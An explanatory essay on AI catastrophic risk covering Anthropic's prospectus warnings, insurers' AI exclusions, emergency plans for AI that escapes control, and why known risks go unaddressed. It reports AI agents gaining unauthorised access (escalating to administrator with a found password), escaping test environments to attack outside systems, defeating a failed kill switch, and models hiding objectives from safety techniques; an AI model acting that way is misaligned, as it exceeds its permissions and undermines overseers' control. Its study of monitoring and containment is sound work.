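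Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or plant weaknesses in its successors. Models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives. Anthropic warned that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

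Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model found a password, used it to become an administrator, changed system settings and accessed somebody's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight.

Despite this candour, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, accuses Anthropic of "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He complains that existential risk is mentioned only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company treats most alignment problems as prosaic. He thinks it wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

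The sentence about existential risk does support his complaint, because it names nobody who holds the concern and gives no probability. Anthropic's staff had been much blunter seven weeks earlier. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly warned about the danger, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Fortune (2026) noted that he was speaking in a personal capacity. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys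 humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, according to Nolan.

Investors can score Hubinger's estimate using the British register's method. A 10 per cent chance over ten years, at a constant rate, is about 5.1 per cent over five years, so the risk scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. That five-year figure is about five times the 1 per cent that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave for a milder catastrophe by 2030, even if AI progresses rapidly. Investors should therefore treat the estimate as one well-placed person's judgement rather than a consensus.

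Anthropic could have told investors that its chief executive and its head of alignment science both put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more. Leaving this out is partly defensible, because a company can't adopt one employee's guess as its own position, and Anthropic's risk reports, which rate the danger from misalignment as "low", cover present models, not those of the next ten years. But it is a fact that these two people hold these views, and disclosing it would have been more informative than most of the 93 pages.

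The business plan in the prospectus is also in tension with Anthropic's safety warnings to investors. Mowshowitz reads the core of the plan as using AI to build better AI, which Anthropic told investors it must achieve to avoid losing to its rivals. Elsewhere, Anthropic conceded that capabilities could "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

### What a risk factor does in law

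A risk factor is a warning to buyers of shares. Long-standing American rules require a company to describe the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contains a material falsehood or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. The company has very few defences, but its directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly.

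These rules make a prospectus more serious than a blog post. The State of AI, a commentary site, argued before the filing that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", and that the company would now have to discuss it in a document its officers and directors sign.

A company can also get into legal trouble by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, over filings that left its data-security warnings unchanged after it had discovered a security failure. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Cases like this are probably part of the reason Anthropic gave a frank account of its four models.

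But securities law only requires the description to be accurate and complete. Suppose a chemical company warns investors that its main tank is corroded and could poison the town next door. If the tank bursts, shareholders will find it hard to claim that the company misled them. The company hasn't promised to repair the tank, and securities law doesn't require it to. The town has to rely on safety regulators and ordinary liability law. An extra warning adds only a few lines of text and may defeat a lawsuit, while leaving one out could be expensive, so companies have a strong incentive to list more risks whether or not they reduce them.

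Investors also have little use for a warning about extinction in particular. If they fear that Anthropic will lose customers to OpenAI, they can buy another company's shares, but switching wouldn't protect them from human extinction, which would make all shares worthless. The share price will therefore barely reflect the risk of extinction, even though it is the largest risk in the prospectus.

The warning could still influence Anthropic's behaviour indirectly. Lucas (2026), in *Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity*, predicts that lawyers will cite the phrase about existential risk in lawsuits. Lawyers for people injured by an AI system may need to show that the developer could have foreseen the danger, and a signed statement that it did foresee the danger would help. The statement would be more useful after a limited accident than after a catastrophe, when there might be no working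 court or no defendant able to pay.

Shareholders can sometimes press a company to act on a risk it has disclosed. Insurance Journal's *NYC Comptroller Levine Urges Anthropic to Pause US IPO* (2026) reports that New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, whose office helps manage the city's pension investments, urged Anthropic to delay its listing until it had addressed concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. The listing went ahead in November. The founders hold a special share that Mowshowitz expects will let them largely run Anthropic indefinitely, so ordinary shareholders now have little chance of using a vote to make the company act.

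### AI in other companies' annual reports

Warnings about AI have quickly spread well beyond the companies that build it. The Conference Board, an American business research group, found in 2025 that 72 per cent of companies in the S&P 500 share index disclosed at least one material AI risk, up from 12 per cent in 2023. The most common risk they disclosed was damage to their reputation.

Smaller companies mention AI less often. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study from Maastricht University, examined more than 30,000 annual filings from over 7,000 American companies. The share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to 43 per cent in 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, and many companies described these risks in general terms or gave little detail on what they were doing about them.

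The number of large companies disclosing AI as a risk rose sixfold in two years, probably because far more of them started using it and their lawyers read one another's filings. The danger to these companies can't have grown that much in that time. Once competitors list a risk, leaving it out begins to look like an omission.

Most of these companies don't mention superintelligence, which is reasonable. A supermarket chain, for example, is no more exposed to it than anyone else and has no special knowledge of it to share with investors. But the chain does know whether an AI agent can change its prices or pay its suppliers without approval, and investors would learn more from a sentence about that than from another paragraph on AI's "evolving risks".

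### Insurers and "silent AI"

Companies can also insure themselves against AI losses. Until recently, their general liability, professional liability and cyber policies often covered these losses unintentionally because no wording excluded AI, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI", according to Lyons (2026) in *Arising Out of AI?*. Insurers had earlier faced the same problem with hacking, which they hadn't priced into their ordinary policies either. They added exclusions and then sold separate cyber insurance.

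In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out what each one removes:

- The broadest applies to general liability policies and removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes harms such as defamation.
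- A narrower version removes only personal and advertising injury.
- The last applies to cover for finished products and completed work, and removes bodily injury and property damage.

The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which the wording defines as a trained system that can create content or responses, including text, images and computer code. If a language model escaped its operator's control and damaged a factory, the broadest exclusion would very probably apply. It is less clear whether the exclusions cover Lyons's example of a badly adjusted AI camera that passes a whole run of defective products. A camera that only accepts or rejects parts may not be "generative", so the manufacturer and its insurer could dispute whether it creates "responses".

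Nobody yet knows how many policies will have these exclusions. By July insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them, but Jergler's sources expected that how widely they were used would become clear only as customers renewed their policies. In September a think tank found that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI and there was no clear standard (Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). By November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers hadn't checked theirs (Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*).

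A company might therefore tell McKinsey that it is mitigating an AI risk because it has insurance, and be wrong.

The insurance broker Marsh has argued against broad AI exclusions. Its chief executive, John Doyle, said they could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" and noted that there had been very few claims so far (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer thinks that AI mostly changes risks that insurers already know, though he was open to the possibility of a risk unique to AI. If a hacker uses AI to break into a company, for example, it makes little sense to separate the AI from the hacking. Marsh has an interest in this argument because brokers make money by arranging cover. The argument is still a good one for everyday losses, but it is less convincing for an AI agent that attacks a company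 without anyone's instructions.

### Ten thousand claims on the same day

Insurers can cover frequent losses as long as they don't all happen together. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 business customers, each with a 0.1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million because of AI. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million. It would see more than 20 claims only about once in 600 years, so it can charge each customer a little over $1,000 a year and keep a modest reserve.

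Now suppose that all 10,000 use the same AI model, and that each year there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a single fault hitting them all. The average cost is still $10 million a year. In most years the insurer pays nothing, but in a year when the fault occurs it owes $10 billion. Premiums based on the average loss would not cover that, so the insurer would go bankrupt unless it also had $10 billion of capital.

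Insurers can't tell from past claims how close they are to this second case, so Doyle wants to understand how AI risks accumulate. Insurers can limit how much they insure, buy insurance from other insurers or exclude the risk. Excluding it is the cheapest option, and it leaves the loss with the customer.

Some specialist insurance for AI exists, but the known amounts are small compared with the losses from a catastrophe. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources said the real figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage at which California's definition of catastrophic risk begins, and 0.3 per cent of the $100 billion in the MIT and Queensland study.

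Anthropic doesn't think insurers could fill this gap. It warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate". *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) adds that the company doubts its current policies are sufficient. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance has already failed to fully pay for a far more ordinary loss, Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has promised to cover some other parties' losses without any upper limit.

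Anthropic can't transfer most of this risk to an insurer, and it couldn't cover the losses itself. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A $1 trillion disaster would cost more than seven times the cash. Anthropic could pay only what it could raise, and the victims or their governments would bear the rest without having agreed to do so.

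Demand for AI insurance is also weak. Neil Kessler, who runs the insurance wholesaler CRC Specialty, says that businesses recognise their exposure to AI but have limited insurance budgets, and that they may not buy until there are real losses (Snape (2026), in *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*). Sales of flood insurance similarly rise after floods.

### Pricing a disaster before it happens

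Terrorism insurance is a precedent for estimating insured losses from events that nobody can predict. After the September 2001 attacks, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with a programme that requires commercial insurers to offer the cover and commits the government to sharing very large losses. The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office collects data from insurers every year to assess their exposure.

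Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. He wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks.

For AI, the Treasury might describe an agent that spreads through a widely used accounting service and destroys the records of 20,000 companies over a weekend. Each insurer would count how many of those companies it covers, read the policies and add up what it would owe. If the average loss were $3 million, the total would be $60 billion, and the Treasury would find out whether the loss was spread across fifty insurers or fell mostly on three.

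This exercise is attractive because it doesn't require estimating how likely the disaster is, which was the hardest part of placing AI on the British risk matrix. An insurer can work out from its own contracts what it would owe in a given scenario. Regulators could then require insurers to hold more capital, or decide in advance whether the government should share the loss.

However, insurers that exclude AI could truthfully report that they would lose nothing, even though their customers would lose $60 billion. The Treasury would therefore have to collect figures for total damage as well as insured losses. Where policies don't mention AI, an insurer might owe everything or nothing depending on a future court ruling, so it would have to report a range. The method also doesn't work for the most extreme outcome, human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

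The existing terrorism insurance programme would be a poor fit for loss of control of AI without new legislation. The law defines terrorism as an act by one or more people trying to coerce the public or the government, which excludes an AI system acting on nobody's behalf. The programme also applies only to the first $100 billion of insured losses a year.

The price of insurance might make AI systems safer, which a risk estimate alone would not do. In *AI Frontiers*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance for AI developers. He objects to letting developers choose their own safety auditors, and argues that an insurer would put its own capital behind its assessment of the risk. A developer with weak safeguards would pay more for insurance, or find no insurer and have to stop.

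This would work best for accidents that an insurer can afford. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $1 trillion one, so it has no financial reason to charge more for the risk of the larger one. The cap on the British register's impact scale causes a similar problem. Insurers could still require safeguards such as access limits and independent tests, which would help with disasters of either size. But if a government wanted the price to reflect the largest losses, it would have to charge developers for that risk itself.

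## What plans exist for an AI system that escapes control?

Limiting the damage while an AI system is out of control requires an emergency plan. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) define emergency preparedness for AI as the ability to detect and prepare for urgent AI-related national security threats. Loss of control is one of the three scenarios they examine. They draw on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts also prepare for threats without knowing their form or timing.

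A plan for an escaped AI system needs at least five things:

1. a way to notice quickly that the system is acting outside its limits
2. a duty to tell the people who could be harmed or could help
3. someone with the authority to order a stop
4. the technical means to stop or isolate the system
5. exercises that show whether the other four work

### What governments have put in place

In February 2026 an MP asked Britain's science department how the government coordinates preparations across departments for a loss of control over AI. The AI minister, Narayan, answered on 5 March that many experts take the possibility seriously. He described the AI Security Institute's research on whether models could evade human control and how prone they are to misbehave. He also mentioned the Alignment Project, a consortium that distributes up to £27 million for research into making AI behave as intended.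 He added that the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps.

He did not name a coordinating mechanism. The research may make an escape less likely, and it could help a response team know what to look for. But it doesn't establish which official takes charge or who can tell a data centre to cut the power.

By the autumn Narayan was talking more about defence. In September he announced £115 million, including money for a government capability to respond to incidents with AI agents. That is much closer to what the MP had asked about. Later that month he said that countries have to "harden and build your defenses" and that testing is "good but clearly insufficient" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). He also hoped to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to bring governments together on AI risk.

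Narayan was mainly thinking of cyberattacks. He also worried about biochemical risks and models that go beyond their instructions, but he thought it took large leaps of logic to conclude that these threaten human existence. That is a workable basis for planning, because a team that can contain an agent loose in a hospital's network is useful whatever the odds of extinction. The team will still need a commander and the legal power to stop a company's machines, which funding alone does not provide.

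According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese national standards committee drafted a guide in 2024 to help companies handle security emergencies in generative AI services, and issued it in September 2025. China also groups AI security incidents with other kinds of emergency. A company that runs a chatbot can use the guide as a starting point, but responding to a frontier model that escaped control would probably require much more than a procedure for service providers.

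### Three degrees of lost control

Responders also need to know what counts as an emergency. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues tried to settle this in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in November 2025. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Stix and colleagues then divided events into three degrees.

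| Degree | Damage | Can people contain it? | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Below about $1.4 billion | Fairly easily | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Above that, but short of an existential catastrophe | Yes, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Human extinction or something as permanent | No | 4 |

Stix and colleagues got the $1.4 billion by adjusting a figure from a 2011 American risk assessment for inflation. That assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues don't count a deviation as loss of control. Their examples of deviations include an AI system that deleted a database after its user had told it to change nothing.

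They place each scenario on a graph of severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) against persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). A scenario with *D* dollars of damage scores

100 × log₁₀(*D*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

This gives 62 for $1.4 billion, 71 for $30 billion (the cheapest of the 12 scenarios), and 100 for $550 trillion (the figure used for human extinction).

Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for both axes because the scenarios seldom provide enough detail to separate them. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph contains no independent information about persistence. Suppose one agent destroys $20 billion of records in ten minutes and then stops, while another does $20 billion of damage over a month and keeps reappearing on new servers. Both score 70 on both axes, even though the authorities have a month to limit the damage from the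 second agent and can only help with the recovery from the first. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic impact may be an imperfect measure and invite others to refine it.

Their practical advice is more useful. Researchers don't agree on which abilities or tendencies in a model would lead to a loss of control, so Stix and colleagues concentrate on three things that the people who deploy it can decide now. Take an electricity company that wants an AI agent to schedule repairs:

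- **Deployment context** is where and for what purpose the company uses the agent. Electricity is critical infrastructure, so the company should work out what else would fail if the agent did, and may decide not to use one.
- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities available to the agent. It needs a calendar and a parts catalogue, but not a connection to the grid's controls.
- **Permissions** are what the agent may do with them. It could read the catalogue freely but order expensive parts only with a manager's approval.

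Limiting an AI system's affordances and permissions is mostly ordinary good practice in computer security, and a company can start without waiting for a breakthrough in AI safety. But this only works if the limits hold, and Stix and colleagues warn that a more advanced system might persuade staff to loosen them.

In the longer term, they expect competition to push organisations into giving AI more access in more important settings. Eventually some systems would have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggered it, a situation they call a "state of vulnerability". The trigger could be a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction. Solving the alignment problem would not remove the danger, because nobody can rule out malfunctions. They conclude that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. Once vulnerable, society would need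 constant monitoring, strict limits on AI systems and emergency plans that are easy to activate.

The argument depends heavily on the words "for ever". If a trigger has a constant 1 per cent chance of occurring each year, the chance of at least one in a century is 63 per cent. If safeguards improve fast enough to halve that yearly chance every year, the chance of a trigger ever occurring never exceeds 2 per cent. The argument is a good reason to prepare and to keep improving safeguards, but it doesn't show that disaster is close, and Stix and colleagues deliberately give no probability.

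### Noticing an escape and stopping it

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels based on what people observe, because a response team can't wait for a damage estimate before acting. Level 0 means no warning signs. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point to the same problem. The escapes of summer 2026 began in tests but reached other organisations' systems, so they probably belong at Level 2 or higher. A government could decide in advance what it will do at each level, as it does with flood warnings.

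OpenAI has the most publicly known experience with AI systems that escape control. On 20 July, it discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Thousands had escaped their test environment and hundreds had joined the attack, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). At the time, OpenAI did not monitor every training and test run in which its models used tools.

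OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that OpenAI built. Simple detectors check a model continuously and pass suspicious activity to more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detection. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

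Monitoring in several stages reduces the number of false alarms that staff must review. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day and its first detector wrongly flags one in a thousand. Staff would face 1,000 false alarms a day and would soon stop taking them seriously. A second stage that cleared 99 per cent of them would leave only ten, but it must not also clear a real alarm. OpenAI says its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

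The next public test of these arrangements came on 20 September, when an agent working on an information-search task sent queries to a public chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the kill switch failed.

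If this was one of the most serious alerts, the staff should have stopped the run about 45 minutes after the breach, but stopping it took about two and three quarter hours. So OpenAI noticed the problem quickly but could not, or did not, act in time. The known result was some messages to a chatbot, but an agent taking one action a second could take 9,000 actions in two and a half hours.

OpenAI may also have missed a hacking attempt by one of its own agents. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent AI research firm, found evidence that the agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to questions about it. Outside researchers can see only the traces an agent leaves on systems they have access to, so they are a useful backup but can't replace a developer's own monitoring.

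These cases were easy in one respect, because OpenAI could presumably switch the agents off. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, notes that no agents left OpenAI's network in the July events, which suggests that they were still running on OpenAI's computers while they broke into other people's.

A model that had copied itself to computers around the world would have no single off switch. 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan*, a summary of reporting by Vox, describes three last resorts that RAND has considered: using another AI to destroy the model, shutting down the internet, and detonating a nuclear weapon so that its electromagnetic pulse can disable electronics. RAND's Michael Vermeer thinks the world is unprepared for this. Shutting down the internet would also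 disrupt hospitals, payments and the response team's own communications, and a nuclear pulse could be worse. Acting while the model still runs on its developer's machines is far less disruptive, which is why two and a half hours matters even when an agent does little harm.

### How quickly could an ordinary company stop its AI?

In February 2026 ISACA, an association for IT audit, security and privacy professionals, polled 681 of them in Europe. ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* reports that 59 per cent did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident. Another 21 per cent, about half of the rest, said their organisation could do so within half an hour.

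These are individuals' answers, and an auditor who doesn't know may work in the same organisation as an engineer who does. ISACA also provides training in AI governance, so it has an interest in finding a shortage of it. But the poll also found that one in five respondents did not know who would be ultimately accountable if an AI system caused harm, and only 42 per cent were confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leaders or regulators.

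However, 40 per cent said that people approve most AI-generated actions before they happen. This should catch some mistakes before anyone needs to shut the system down, if the approvers have time to review the actions.

A company can make a lot of progress with few resources by listing the accounts and systems each agent uses, naming the people who may revoke its access (including someone on the night shift), and timing how long they take to do so.

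### Who can order a stop?

Four decisions in 2026 show who has actually stopped or restricted advanced models.

| Decision | Who decided | How fast | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | OpenAI | Stopped the riskiest runs immediately, then paused some training for two weeks | Its own |
| Anthropic's pause | Anthropic | Several weeks' pause after incidents reported in late July | Its own |
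| OpenAI's second pause | OpenAI | Announced five days after the escape of 20 September | Its own |
| Restriction on two Anthropic models | US Commerce Department | Anthropic complied the same day | Export controls |

#### The companies' pauses

OpenAI's first pause covered only reinforcement learning for the newest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer but continued with smaller ones. The public learned of the two-week pause on 18 August, about four weeks after OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic also disclosed its pause after the fact. One of the incidents that led to Anthropic's pause was a British government test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

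In September OpenAI said that before resuming training, it would confirm that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions and then have testers attack the system again. It also expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. President Trump, by contrast, told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

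OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met its conditions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. This is a reasonable way to run a company, but the same leaders are also responsible for keeping up with Anthropic and Google. OpenAI deserves some credit for pausing twice at what it called "great cost", since no American regulator had ordered it to.

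Staff on duty may find it harder to stop a training run than the chief executive would. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments and developers foster strong safety cultures. In practice, that would mean an engineer could halt an expensive training run because of an ambiguous alert without suffering for it if the alert proved false.

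#### The directive of 12 June

The American government has shown that it can act much faster than a legislature. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the company received a government letter at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June ordering it to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer the same day.

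The Commerce Department issued the order, according to Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The government feared that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards. Nobody alleged that the models had escaped, so the episode tested the government's ability to stop a model, not its response to a loss of control.

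Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific reasons. It said it had seen evidence of only a narrow weakness, which exposed minor flaws that other companies' models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying this, but its complaint about the process is fair, because a company can't fix a problem that the government won't describe. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. In an emergency, officials may have to act before they can fully explain why, so such a law would also need to require a quick review of their decision afterwards.

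The government first allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again. On 30 June, eighteen days after the order, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic also agreed to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release.

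Export controls would be hard to use against an escaped model. They restrict who may have a technology, and the June order did not stop Anthropic's American staff from running the two models internally, which is the kind of work in which the summer's escapes began. The European Commission's new power to order a model's withdrawal is better suited, although companies may dispute whether it applies before a model is released.

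Sudden orders also create a problem for customers. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every internal tool that relied on the two models and prepare a substitute. Officials have a strong reason to hesitate before switching off a model that a hospital or bank can't work without, so fallback arrangements are also part of an emergency plan.

Such interventions may become more common. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey completed two days before the June order, the median expert saw a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The June order did not count, because both models had already been released.

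### Who has to be told?

The European, Californian and New York rules give developers one to 15 days to report serious incidents, depending on the law and the harm. These reports help regulators learn from an incident, but they are mostly too slow to warn the next victim of an agent that is still active.

In September, OpenAI warned several federal agencies that agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer. In one case, agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and posted it elsewhere without being asked. According to Condon, neither the SEC nor the Department of Education found that the agents had reached private data or damaged anything. If the agents had been copying private records, a warning in September would have come far too late.

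Public databases are slower still. The OECD compiles its incident monitor from press coverage and uses AI to generate the summaries. Researchers can use it to count incidents, but it won't include an escape that the press hasn't reported.

Escapes can also cross borders. OpenAI's agents affected government websites in Australia as well as the United States. Australia is an ally and could ask what had happened, but if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry, officials there might reasonably take it for an American attack.

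This is the best argument for the incident channel that the United States and China announced in late September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House described "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote "AI incidents". "SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the channel is not limited to superintelligence as researchers use the term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which was to meet by November.

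The sentence announcing the channel does not define an incident or require either side to call. Each government also has a reason to stay silent, since calling would mean admitting to its main rival that one of its leading companies had lost control of a model. The side receiving the call would have to decide whether to believe it, which would be easier for officials who already know each other. This fits the full title of *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary on the plan by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), which says that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking".

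### Exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise on the political side of such a crisis. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president on security, and had to recommend a response to an AI emergency. Repeating the scenario with several groups can show whether a decision depends on the situation or on the participants.

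A government that ran this exercise with its real officials could learn whether they know who has the power to stop a company's models, and whether they would use a hotline to Beijing. The exercise would not test whether the automatic shutdown works. On 20 September the monitoring raised the alarm, but the automatic shutdown failed. To find such a fault beforehand, a developer has to set off the alarm on a harmless run and time how long everything takes to stop.

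## Why do flagged risks stay unaddressed, and is that ever right?

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. Officials had named and scored the risk, made the health department responsible for it and run exercises on it. When Covid-19 arrived, the government virtually abandoned its only pandemic strategy. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, concluded in its first report, *Module 1 report* (2024), that Britain had been ill prepared for a catastrophe.

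Pandemics should be easier to plan for than AI risks, because there have been many pandemics and doctors know a good deal about how diseases spread. If planning can fail badly even for a familiar danger, a lack of knowledge can't be the only reason AI risks go unaddressed.

### How Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic

Before Covid-19, the national risk assessment had two scenarios for infectious disease. In the 2019 edition, an influenza pandemic would make half the population ill and kill 820,000 people. Any other new disease would kill 200 and harm another 2,000. Covid-19 was a new disease that spread on the scale of an influenza pandemic, so neither scenario covered it.

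Even for influenza, the government had planned mostly to cope. Its 2011 strategy assumed that half the population would develop symptoms and that 2.5 per cent of those people would die. In Britain's 2020 population of 67 million, that would be 837,500 deaths. Hallett points out that being "well prepared" meant being able to manage that many deaths, not to prevent them. Officials thought a new virus would be impossible to contain, so they gave little thought to large-scale testing and contact tracing.

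Some of the preparations may never have existed. Between 2008 and 2019, officials repeatedly wrote in the risk assessments that the health department had a national plan for SARS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. The Inquiry asked for the plan but never received one, and Hallett is not satisfied that it ever existed. In 2018, Northern Ireland's health department recorded in its own risk register that inadequate planning could leave health services unable to respond to an emergency. The department did too little about this, which the Inquiry heard was due to a lack of resources.

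Pandemic influenza would have passed the first three of the five tests, since it had a name, a score and an owner, but would have done badly on the last two. Sir Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the risk assessment fairly well to handle emergencies but unevenly to prevent them. He raised the matter twice more in 2014, and told the Inquiry he was "beginning to sound like a broken record".

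### Who is harmed and who could prevent it

One explanation for the gap in AI is that the people who could reduce a risk are not the ones it threatens most. The experts in the Delphi study also rated each group's responsibility by its duty to act, ability to act and part in causing the harm. They rated vulnerability by how exposed a group is and how badly it would suffer. MIT reports that they rated developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it as most responsible, and AI users and the public as most vulnerable.

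Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth $5 billion to the world. But if the developer could lose at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, the safeguard is worth only $500 million to the company, half its cost.

However, the same mismatch exists in industries that manage risk well. Airline passengers are the most vulnerable to a crash, but engineers and regulators do most of the work of preventing one. The MIT researchers note that such industries compensate for the mismatch through mandatory standards, enforcement, liability and a public that expects very low risk, and that these are new or missing for AI. So the mismatch causes neglect mainly where the law allows it. It explains less about why extinction risk is neglected, because a developer's executives would die too. It explains neglect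 of the risks from autonomous weapons much better, since the civilians a faulty weapon might hit often live in another country and can't vote out the government that bought it.

### The cost of slowing down alone

Competition could explain why executives continue work that they believe endangers them too. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that if it were possible to slow development effectively, "we think that would likely be a good thing".

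In a hypothetical case with two equally advanced developers, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both keep going, 4 per cent if both pause, and 9 per cent if only one pauses, because the other still reaches the dangerous stage. A developer that pauses alone falls behind and reduces the risk by only one percentage point, although it would gladly pause if the other did too, since that would reduce the risk by six.

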